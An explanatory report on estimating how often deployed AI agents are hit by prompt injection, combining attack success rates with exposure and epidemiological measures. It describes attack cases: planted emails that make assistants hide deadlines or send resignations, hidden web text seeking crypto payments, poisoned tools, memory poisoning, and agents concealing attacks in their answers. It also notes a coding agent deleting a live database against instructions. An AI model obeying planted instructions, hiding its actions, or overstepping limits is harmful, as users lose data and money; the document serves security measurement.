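# Estimating how often AI agents are attacked in deployment from attack success rates

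## Attacks on tool-using agents, and the gap between tests and incidents

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by opening web pages, sending email, editing files or running code on a user's behalf. It reads a lot of material written by strangers, who can hide instructions in a web page or an email and hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers test how often this works and usually publish the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that succeed under stated test conditions.

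An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. A security test alone cannot show how often people attack agents, how often agents encounter those attacks, or how many of the agents in use have carried out a stranger's instruction. Estimating those frequencies requires combining the success rate with data on what attackers do, what agents read, and how people have configured the agents they use.

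### How planted text redirects an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop inside a program. The program gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model writes a call to one of the tools, such as a request to list unread mail. The program executes the call and appends the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next call or a final answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent similarly, as a system that perceives its surroundings, keeps state between turns, plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

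Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explain in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agent designs generally have to merge the developer's trusted instructions with outside data into a single input. As a result, a model has no reliable way to tell which parts of that input carry authority.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have mostly solved. An attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what counts as data, so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece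 of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of an attack working by training the model to give instructions priority or by marking outside material as data, but David C thinks they may never bring the odds to zero.

The same agent can respond differently to the same task on two runs, as CAISI points out, so a planted instruction may work on one run and fail on the next. This is part of why researchers report attack success as a rate.

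Security researchers call the general technique prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates two forms by where the text enters. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions as input, for instance in a chat message. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in outside content that the agent later reads while working for someone else. The planted text may change not only the agent's answer but also which tool the model calls and what it passes to that tool. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

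*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the example of an assistant that sorts email. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. An attacker has already sent an email that looks like marketing but contains an instruction for the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of this email along with the others. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it calls the tool that marks mail as read, then writes an ordinary-looking summary of everything else. The user has no reason to look further and misses the deadline.

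This example involves several events that are counted separately. An encounter occurs when an agent takes in content that carries an attack, as this agent did when it read the fake email. A compromise occurs when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, here by marking the deadline message as read. The missed deadline is a harm event if it leaves somebody worse off. Each stage can occur without the next. The attacker's email leads to no encounter if the user never asks for a summary or a spam filter removes it first. An encounter leads to no compromise if the model reads the instruction and ignores it. A compromise might also cause no harm, for example because the user had already seen the deadline message on a phone.

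OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that the company's own automated attacker wrote to test its browser agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used the attack to harden the product. The test shows that the attack was possible against the agent at the time, but not whether anyone else had tried it.

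### Where attackers can place instructions

An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a dangerous action for the agent to take. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these the source and the sink. An agent that reads the whole web but can only print a summary has many sources and few sinks. The sources fall into a handful of channels, and the differences between them affect any estimate of how often agents are attacked.

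Web pages are the most open channel because anyone can publish one, but the attacker then has to wait for an agent to visit. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is evidence that people are attempting such attacks, but we would need data on the agents' activity to know whether any agent read the text or made a payment.

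Attackers can pick their target when they use email and documents, including attachments, calendar invitations, shared files and documents that people routinely submit to businesses. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's screening system approve it for interview.

Code repositories matter because coding agents read nearly everything in them. The competition scenarios placed instructions in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, all places an outsider could plausibly write to. Coding agents can often run commands as well, so an instruction planted in a repository could lead to serious harm in few steps.

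Tool descriptions and installable add-ons are less obvious routes of attack. An agent reads descriptions of its tools to choose among them, so anyone who writes a description can put text into the agent's input. Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and a malicious server can hide instructions in the descriptions it supplies. Users also install "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that a tool can behave well while someone inspects it and change after deployment. A malicious add-on may also expose an agent to attack every time the agent uses it, whereas a malicious web page might do so once.

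The remaining channel is direct input, where the attacker talks to the agent. This is mainly a concern for agents that serve the public. For example, a customer might invent a story to get a refund from a support agent.

Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources on attacks of all these kinds and catalogued 284 distinct attacks. They counted 70 that manipulate tools and MCP servers and 57 that inject prompts through ordinary content, but they warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what agents face in practice. The counts reflect what researchers have written about, and researchers have reasons, such as novelty, to prefer some attacks to others.

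Of the 34 attacks in the review that poison an agent's memory or the collection of documents it searches, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned material. This affects counting because the encounter and the compromise can be far apart in time, and a log of a single session may contain only one of them.

### Exploitable and exploited

Computer security already distinguishes between software flaws that attackers could use and those they have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of the second kind, and CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains what qualifies. "Exploitable" refers to how easily an attacker could take advantage of a flaw, which depends on factors such as the skill required and whether working attack code is public. "Exploited" means there is reliable evidence that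 someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Security research and proofs of concept (code that shows an attack would work) do not count as exploitation.

CISA's definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts, such as attacks on a system that turns out not to be vulnerable or on a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers). A confirmed report that attackers are exploiting a flaw may therefore describe attempts with no victims.

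In ordinary software, the number of known flaws is a poor guide to the number exploited. According to CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, the agency knew of about 250,000 vulnerabilities when its list of exploited ones reached 1,000, or roughly one in 250. This ratio somewhat understates exploitation, because CISA lists a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that it has been exploited and a clear fix. There is also no particular reason to expect the same ratio for agents.

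*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies the same distinction to agents, separating demonstrated capability from realised harm in 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything in the email. The paper describing this called it a "real-world exploit", but the registry codes it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes, and the registry treats this case as real loss. The account of that case involves no attacker, so a count of agent incidents can include events that were not attacks.

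Attack success rates measure only exploitability, even when they are high and the attack is realistic. OpenAI's 2026 post reproduces an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported the year before. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request, to research the day's emails and check every source on a new-employee process. The 50% applies to inboxes that already contain that email and to users who make a similar request. The test did not measure how many such inboxes there were.

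Dziemian and colleagues found that every model in their competition was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. They describe the results as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability rather than real-world attack frequencies", because contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, since the competition did not study attackers who adapt over several exchanges. Even a perfect measurement of vulnerability would not show how often agents are attacked in deployment, because the organisers supplied the attackers and placed every attack in front of an agent. Estimating that frequency would require observing how many attackers there are and how often their attacks reach deployed agents.

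### Two hasty inferences

People who skip over this gap tend to do it in one of two directions.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants found at least one successful attack against every model. Attackers can therefore hijack agents, but it follows that they are hijacking many of them only if several other things are also true. Enough people have to be planting instructions, which presumably depends on whether this pays better than ordinary phishing or fraud. The instructions have to reach agents that have the tools and permissions the attack needs. And the attacks in circulation have to work reasonably well on agents as people run them, including any safeguards around the model. OpenAI, for example, says that when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either asks the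 user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

Chu's survey makes a mild version of this inference. It cites a vulnerability in a browser extension and an espionage campaign run with AI as confirmation that attackers are actively exploiting agents' tools and the wider ecosystem around them. A vulnerability alone does not count as exploitation under CISA's definition. The espionage campaign was a real attack, but its operators used an AI system to attack other people's networks rather than hijacking someone else's agent.

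Dziemian and colleagues come close to the same step when they observe that even low success rates mean meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. They may well be right, but it depends on how many of those inputs carry an attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items a day and attacks succeed 0.5% of the time. The expected rate of compromise would be five a day if every item were an attack, but about one every 550 years if one item in a million were. Both proportions of attacks are invented, and the competition results are equally consistent with either.

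The opposite inference is that people report few hijackings, so few occur. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper about incident reporting for agents, draws this inference. It says that research on agent security has produced "relatively few documented operational incidents", and in the next sentence refers to the attacks' "currently low prevalence". The inference holds only if people notice most hijackings, recognise them as hijackings, and report them where others can count them.

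Users may not notice an attack, or may not recognize it as one. In the Gray Swan competition, a successful attack generally had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer, and contestants did this thousands of times. Users could in principle inspect the record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. Even when the damage is visible, a hijacked agent that deletes a database may look much like one that made a mistake. Companies that run agents see more than users do, and OpenAI says that in most of the cases it is aware of, attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This is useful evidence, but attacks that succeed quietly are less likely to be among those cases.

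Judging whether reported hijackings are few also requires knowing how many agents are in use. Twenty reports would imply a much higher rate among ten thousand agents than among a hundred million. A low count now is also weak evidence about later years. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked only around 2010, and warns that a similar wave of breaches "may follow" for prompt injection. A short list of reports could mean that hijackings are rare, or that they are fairly common but mostly go unseen. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of ascertainment, the share of true events that people detect and report.

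## What is being estimated: attempts, compromises and affected deployments

Ascertainment is a share of true events, so estimating it requires deciding what counts as an event. Suppose an attacker publishes a web page with a planted instruction. Over a month, 400 agents read the page, 12 of them obey the instruction, and 3 of their users lose money. That is one attempt, 400 encounters, 12 compromises and 3 harm events. A journalist could accurately report it as one attack, 12 attacks or 400 attacks.

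### Events and states

Epidemiologists distinguish new events from existing conditions, and their definitions apply to agents with little change. *Summarizing Data*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines incidence as the occurrence of new cases in a population over a period. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given moment or during a given period.

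Incidence can be a proportion, which divides new cases by the number of people at the start, or a rate, which divides them by the total time people were observed while still at risk. In one of the CDC's examples, a study follows 2,100 women for up to four years and finds 16 new cases of heart disease. Most of the women drop out early, so the total is only 6,400 years of observation, and the rate is 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years. Dividing by 8,400 person-years (2,100 women times four years) gives 1.9, which is too low because it assumes that the women who left stayed healthy to the end.

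A rate suits agents better for the same reason, since people often set them up and abandon them. An agent that someone runs for three months contributes a quarter of a deployment-year. But a rate treats all time as equivalent, so ten deployments watched for one year count the same as one watched for ten years. That assumption is doubtful because a model update can suddenly change an agent's resistance to attack.

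Six quantities are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence of encounters | Occasions on which an agent takes in content that carries an attack | Deployment-years |
| Incidence of compromises | Encounters in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction | Deployment-years |
| Incidence of harm events | Compromises that cause a loss to anyone | Deployment-years |
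| Prevalence of contaminated content | Items that carry an attack on a given date | All items in the channel |
| Prevalence of vulnerable deployments | Deployments that at least one attack from a stated set can compromise | All deployments in the population |
| Prevalence of compromised deployments | Deployments with at least one compromise in the period | All deployments in the population |

The share of deployments that are vulnerable depends heavily on which attacks the estimate covers, because almost any agent is probably vulnerable to at least one attack in a large enough set.

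The denominator should contain only deployments that could become cases. The CDC gives the example of ovarian cancer, for which the population at risk excludes men. Similarly, an agent that reads only files its owner wrote is not at risk from malicious web pages. Including such agents in the denominator would lower the estimated rate of web attacks, even though agents that do read web pages would be attacked just as often.

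Prevalence at a given moment also depends on how long the condition lasts. Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, shows that in a steady state, prevalence divided by one minus prevalence equals the incidence rate times the average duration. Colds are common, for example, but few people have one on any particular day because colds are short. If agents suffer 0.1 compromises per deployment-year and each lasts an hour, about one deployment in 88,000 is compromised at any moment. If each lasts 60 days, about 1.6% of deployments are.

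Compromises of agents with memory could plausibly last a long time. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that a passing injection can affect later sessions when untrusted content can directly enter an agent's stored memory. Little is known about how long compromises last, so it is easier to estimate the share of deployments compromised at least once in a period.

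### The unit of analysis

Even when the event being counted is fixed, the rate depends on the unit. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages in a month over 50 sessions. Five of the pages carry an attack, and the agent reads all five in the same session. The attacks reached 0.5% of the pages, 2% of the sessions and, if this agent is the only deployment counted, 100% of deployments. If the agent is one of 200 at a company and the others encountered no attacks, the attacks reached 0.5% of the company's deployments. In a survey of organisations, the company would count as one attacked organisation.

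Larger units have more exposure to attack, so a larger share of them is usually affected. A survey that asks companies whether any of their agents had an incident will normally produce a higher percentage than a survey of the agents themselves. Converting one percentage into the other requires data on how many agents each company runs and how unevenly the incidents are distributed.

Security tests have the same problem. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) runs each test case five times under each condition and counts a case as hijacked if at least three of the runs select the attacker's target. If an attack worked on exactly two runs in every case, the success rate would be 40% per run and 0% per case. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant false memories in agents. One of its analyses counts a sample as injected if any of several attack variants succeeds, then divides by the number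 of samples. If exactly one of ten variants worked on each sample, the success rate would be 100% per sample but 10% per attack-sample pair.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates some population quantity. The quantity depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what conditions they work under. It also depends on how results are aggregated, for instance whether the rate describes one try or the best of several. To estimate compromises, the success rate has to use the same unit as the count of encounters it multiplies. An attack that works 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 50 independent tries about 64% of the time, and multiplying that 64% by a count of single encounters would overstate compromises by a factor of about 32.

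### From exposure to expected compromises

Over one year, an agent in one deployment reads $N$ items from one channel, such as the web. This number is its exposure. A share $d$ of these items, the attack density, carries an attack, so the agent should have $N \times d$ encounters with attacks on average. If each encounter leads to a compromise with probability $s$, the expected number of compromises is $N \times d \times s$.

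Most agents read from several channels, and $N$, $d$ and $s$ differ among them. Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so the total for a population comes from summing over every deployment $i$ and every channel $j$:

$$\text{expected compromises} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} N_{ij} \times d_{ij} \times s_{ij}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads 20,000 web pages a year, one page in 100,000 carries an attack, and 2% of these attacks work. The agent would encounter 0.2 attacks a year and be compromised 0.004 times. If it also reads 5,000 emails a year, and one in 10,000 carries an attack that works 1% of the time, that adds 0.5 encounters and 0.005 compromises. The total is 0.009 compromises a year, or about one every 111 years. A million such agents would have 9,000 compromises a year.

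The density has to describe what this deployment reads, which may differ a lot from a random sample of the channel. The success rate has to describe the attacks that the deployment meets in that channel, against the agent as its operator runs it, with its safeguards switched on.

The success rate must also be measured only over runs in which the agent read the injected text, and many tests don't check whether it did. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted instructions in simulated apps and recorded whether the text reached the agent. In runs that combined the injection with other hazards, the text reached the agent 56.0% of the time, averaged over 16 models. Agents followed the instruction in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. Since $N \times d$ already counts only what agents read, the formula needs a figure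 like the 19.5%. Using the 10.2% would discount for unread attacks twice.

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% as the planted text was placed later in the agent's sequence of tool results. Some of the decline came from agents resisting the attack, but $s$ should exclude the part that came from agents finishing their task before they reached the planted text.

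Failing to check whether the attack text reached the model can also inflate a success rate. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) attributes most of a reported 62.8% success rate for a small open model to attack text that never arrived and to faulty scoring. After both problems were corrected, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed it in none.

To get from compromises to harm events, the formula needs one more factor, $h$, the probability that a compromise causes a loss:

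$$\text{expected harm events} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} N_{ij} \times d_{ij} \times s_{ij} \times h_{ij}$$

Here $h$ is a share of compromises, not of encounters. *Hidden in Memory* calculates its end-to-end rate the same way. It multiplies together the share of samples in which the attack writes a false memory, the share of those samples in which the agent later retrieves it, and the share of samples with a retrieval in which the agent uses it.

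This structure resembles a standard one in security. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, which belongs to the Open FAIR method, describes risk in terms of how often losses are likely to occur and how large they are likely to be. It calls any action against an asset a threat event, whether or not the action succeeds, and defines vulnerability as the conditional probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. In these terms, $N \times d$ roughly corresponds to the frequency of threat events, and vulnerability covers both $s$ and $h$. Multiplying the frequency of harm events by the average loss per event gives the expected loss.

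Open FAIR measures loss from the viewpoint of one stakeholder, usually the organisation that owns the asset. If a hijacked agent sends fraudulent messages to strangers, the strangers' losses are harm events as defined here, but the operator's FAIR analysis would include them only if they led to a loss for the operator, for example through a lawsuit. The Open Group also expects most losses to be small, with a remote chance of a very large one, so the average loss may depend mostly on a few events that a short record is likely to miss.

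Another option is to count from the attackers' side. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. This works well when each attempt has a definite target. When an attacker plants text on a web page, one attempt can lead to any number of encounters, so starting from what agents read is easier.

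Nine cybersecurity experts in their study estimated how AI assistance would change each factor, and the estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The same probably holds here, because reasonable people could disagree about attack density by several powers of ten, while a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

### Why multiplying averages fails

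When data is limited, we can replace the sum with the number of deployments times the average number of encounters per deployment times the average success rate, but only if encounters and success rates are uncorrelated across deployments.

Imagine 1,000 deployments. In 900 of them, the agent has one encounter a year and attacks succeed 10% of the time. The other 100 belong to heavy users with better safeguards, and each has 50 encounters a year with a success rate of 1%. The lightly used agents suffer 900 × 1 × 0.10 = 90 compromises a year and the heavily used ones suffer 100 × 50 × 0.01 = 50, for a total of 140.

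The average deployment has 5.9 encounters, and the average success rate is 9.1%. Multiplying these by 1,000 deployments gives about 537 compromises, nearly four times the true number. This estimate is too high because the many small users with weak defences raise the average success rate, while most encounters happen to well-defended users. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance between encounters and success rate is strongly negative.

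Multiplying averages can also underestimate the total. If the heavily used agents had the 10% success rate and the others 1%, the true total would be 509, but multiplying averages would give only 112. This case might be more realistic if attackers seek out busy agents with weak defences.

In Lia and Dipta's results, multiplying the average share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent (56.0%) by the average share in which agents then followed it (19.5%) gives 10.9%, but the measured average was 10.2%. The product exceeds the measured average if models that encounter the text in more runs tend to follow it less often. The gap is small because the 16 models all faced the same tasks. I expect much larger differences among real deployments.

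Analysts can avoid this error by calculating compromises separately for groups of deployments with similar exposure and safeguards, then adding the results. If only one success rate is available, it should be an average weighted by encounters. In the first example above, that rate is 140 / 5,900, or about 2.4%, and multiplying it by 5,900 encounters gives the correct total. The Open Group's taxonomy assumes that its risk factors are independent and identically distributed, so an analyst who puts population averages into it could make the same error without noticing.

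### From compromises to affected deployments

If 1,000 deployments have a total of 140 compromises and some are compromised more than once, fewer than 14% of the deployments are compromised. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* counts only a person's first episode of an illness when calculating prevalence over a period. Likewise, the share of deployments compromised at least once should count only each deployment's first compromise.

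If compromises occur in a deployment independently and at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of no compromise is $\exp(-\lambda)$, so the probability of at least one is $1 - \exp(-\lambda)$. Hanley (2018), in *Going from the incidence rate (or hazard rate) function*, illustrates this with medical interns who suffer needle injuries at a rate of 0.0975 a month. If a new intern replaces each injured one, the expected number of injuries over 12 months is 1.17. This number is greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability. The chance that a given intern gets through the year uninjured is $\exp(-1.17)$, or 31%, so the risk of at least one injury is 69%.

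Each lightly used agent in the example has an expected 0.1 compromises a year, which gives a 9.5% chance of at least one, or about 86 of the 900 deployments. Each heavily used agent has an expected 0.5, which gives a 39.3% chance, or about 39 of the 100. The total is about 125 deployments, or 12.5%. As with the formula for compromises, the chance has to be calculated for each deployment before averaging. Putting the overall average of 0.14 into the exponential gives 13.1%, and putting in the mistaken 0.537 gives 42%.

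For risks below about 20%, Rothman considers rate times time a good approximation to the exponential formula. The exponential formula gives the share of initially unaffected deployments that become compromised during the year. The prevalence for the period also includes deployments that were already compromised on the first day.

The 12.5% falls if compromises cluster within deployments. Suppose they come in bursts of five, perhaps because an agent that obeys one message in a thread goes on to obey the rest. The 140 compromises then form only 28 bursts, and about 2.7% of deployments are affected. If no deployment were compromised more than once, the figure would be 14%, the highest possible share for 140 compromises.

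Lasting differences in vulnerability have a similar effect. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a newly drawn case each time from repeated attacks on the same case, and lets the success probability vary between cases. Only the average success probability matters when each attack faces a new case, but the variation also matters when the same case is attacked repeatedly, because most of the successes may fall on a few easy cases. If attacks in the example succeeded 10% of the time against 10 of the heavily used agents and never against the other 90, there would still be 50 compromises in total among them, but only about 10 of these agents would be affected instead of 39, and the overall share of agents affected would fall to 9.6%.

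### Hard cases

Under the definitions used here, an incident can be a compromise even if nobody meant harm and the agent didn't hide what it did. Some web pages carry jokes, such as a hidden line telling any AI to answer in rhyme. If an agent summarising the page for its user obeys, this counts as a compromise, though $h$ is close to zero. The Open Group doesn't require malice either, and counts a technician tripping over a power cord as a threat event, which becomes a loss event only if the cord comes out. Dziemian and colleagues scored attacks both on the tool action alone and on the action together with what the user could see, but only the action matters for counting compromises.

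An analyst could reasonably exclude pranks, but would have to exclude them from both $d$ and $s$. If $d$ included many pranks and $s$ came from tests of data theft, their product would describe neither pranks nor data theft.

Site owners also write instructions to deter scrapers, programs that copy their pages in bulk. To decide whether an agent that follows such instructions has been compromised, it helps to ask whether the owner has authority over what they request. An owner can reasonably ask an AI system not to copy the page, so an agent that leaves in response has not been compromised. But the owner has no authority over what the agent tells its user, so an agent that follows hidden instructions to fill its report with nonsense has been compromised, even if the owner only wanted to protect the site.

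This choice could affect the totals considerably. Lia and Dipta also tested messages from people with some connection to the task who asked for a change that only the user could authorise. Agents followed these requests in 46.2% of the runs where they read the messages, more than twice the rate for injected text.

A compromise is complete only when the agent has carried out the attacker's instruction. Suppose a hijacked model tries to send a file to an attacker, but the software asks the user to approve and the user refuses. This is an encounter without a compromise. If the agent had sent the file and then recalled it, that would be a compromise, though possibly a harmless one. Lia and Dipta similarly count an injected instruction as followed even if the agent later reverses the action.

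The formula should include the prompt's effect only once. If the model attempts the transfer in 10% of encounters and users, when prompted, block 80% of those attempts, $s$ is 2%. Also reducing $h$ by 80% to account for the prompt would understate harm fivefold.

The last case is a poisoned add-on that 5,000 deployments install. The attacker made one attempt, and an incident registry might list one event. If each deployment uses the add-on 200 times a year and each use exposes the agent to the attack, there are a million encounters a year. A success rate of 1% per encounter would give 10,000 compromises. If the encounters were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 4,300 deployments would be compromised at least once. If success depended entirely on how people had configured their agents, the same 10,000 compromises could all occur in 50 deployments.

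In epidemiology, a point-source epidemic is an outbreak from a single shared exposure, such as contaminated food at a restaurant. Shared exposure doesn't necessarily change the expected share of deployments affected, but it makes that share vary widely from year to year. If an add-on like this appeared once a decade, the long-run average would be 1,000 compromises a year. An estimate based on one year's data would miss these compromises entirely unless the add-on appeared that year, in which case it would be ten times too high.

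## What an attack success rate measures

The success rate $s$ is the easiest factor in the formula to measure, because researchers can supply the attacks themselves. Published values can still differ by a factor of ten or more for the same model. An analyst choosing among them has to know what counted as success in each test, which attacks it included and how many tries the attacker had.

### Criteria, goals and conditions

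Chouldechova and colleagues compare a security test to a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients who took a new drug in a trial survived for three years, doctors use that number to estimate survival among patients in general. The estimate depends on who enrolled, and comparing it with another drug's two-year survival rate would be a mistake. An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability in some wider population of attacks, but researchers often don't define that population.

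Defining the probability that an attack succeeds requires success criteria, a goal distribution (how often attackers pursue each goal) and conditions, such as what attackers know, what resources they have and whether they can practise on the target. A test can only approximate these. It uses a judge (a program, a person or another language model) in place of the success criteria, and a finite list of tasks in place of the goal distribution. Changing any of these changes the probability that the test estimates, even if the model stays the same.

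In jailbreaking, a user tries to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. One published jailbreaking study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The newer method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one drew only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the extra tries alone could explain the gap.

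Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older model. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

The list of goals can also be wrong. All 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly did. A test that includes the other nine will count successes when the model has done nothing wrong. The equivalent for an agent would be a planted instruction that the user wouldn't mind the agent following.

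Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely work. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The test will then report, on average,

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 48%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 0.2%, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, six times too high. A program that checks whether the agent made a particular tool call should rarely count a failed attack as a success, so it is a better choice for agents that resist most attacks.

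### The Gray Swan competition

The Gray Swan competition is a useful case because Dziemian and colleagues describe its rules in detail. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Excluding four trial scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent called text-based tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8.

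Each scenario began partway through a task. The contestant could see the conversation so far, the target action, and which tools the agent had already used, but not the tools' full definitions. The contestant then wrote one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email, and saw the agent's response before trying again. The agent always received the planted text, so the results are rates per encounter, as $s$ requires.

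The success criteria fit less well, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted and also hid the attack in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents were compromised, by a factor of about two for Gemini and four for Claude.

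An attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Contestants could try an attack many times and ask for a verdict only when it seemed to have worked. They asked for one on about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts, and the published rates count the rest as failures. The success rate is 3.2% across all attempts and 12.8% across those submitted for a verdict. The lower figure is closer to what an attacker achieves per encounter, unless contestants often overlooked their own successes.

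Contestants' effort was uneven. They could switch freely between scenarios and models, whose names the organisers hid, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One contestant wrote 63 successful attacks with nearly the same text, which claimed that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's success rate and how many people attacked it, which makes the ranking of models more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

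It also means the published error margins are probably too small. For agents with text-based tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow. But attempts by one person who keeps adjusting the same idea are not independent, and the success rate in a second competition with different contestants could easily fall outside the interval.

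### Reweighting to a real attack mix

Any test reflects the attacks that its participants chose to write. An analyst who knows the attack mix in deployment can partly correct for this by weighting the success rate for each type of attack by how common the type really is:

$$s = \sum_{k} w_k \times s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of encounters that involve attacks of type $k$, and $s_k$ is the success rate of that type in the test. The competition's success rate was 4.82% for agents with text-based tools, 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. If 70% of real encounters happened to coding agents, 20% to agents with text-based tools and 10% to computer-use agents, $s$ would be 3.0%. If 80% happened to agents with text-based tools and 10% to each of the others, it would be 4.4%.

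Whatever the weights, the result stays between 2.51% and 4.82%, so they matter less than the choice of model, which changes the rate by a factor of 17. Reweighting within one model is better because models have different weak points. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time for computer use and 8.9% for text-based tools, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The types also must not overlap. Dziemian and colleagues sorted attempts by 27 strategies. One of these, planting fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, worked 4.3% of the time. But each attempt has about four strategy labels, so the shares would add up to roughly 400%. An analyst would need to regroup the attempts into separate types before weighting them.

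Reweighting fails when a type of attack is missing from the test, because no choice of weights can supply its success rate. Each scenario in the competition lasted a single turn, so the results cannot include attacks that plant a false memory in one session and take effect in another. If a share $u$ of real encounters involves untested types, $s$ could be anywhere from $(1-u) \times s_{\text{tested}}$ to that value plus $u$. With 10% untested and a tested rate of 3.0%, the range is 2.7% to 12.7%. The possible error is larger relative to the tested rate when that rate is low. If an agent's tested rate is 0.5% and 1% of encounters involve untested types, the true rate could be about three times as high as the tested rate.

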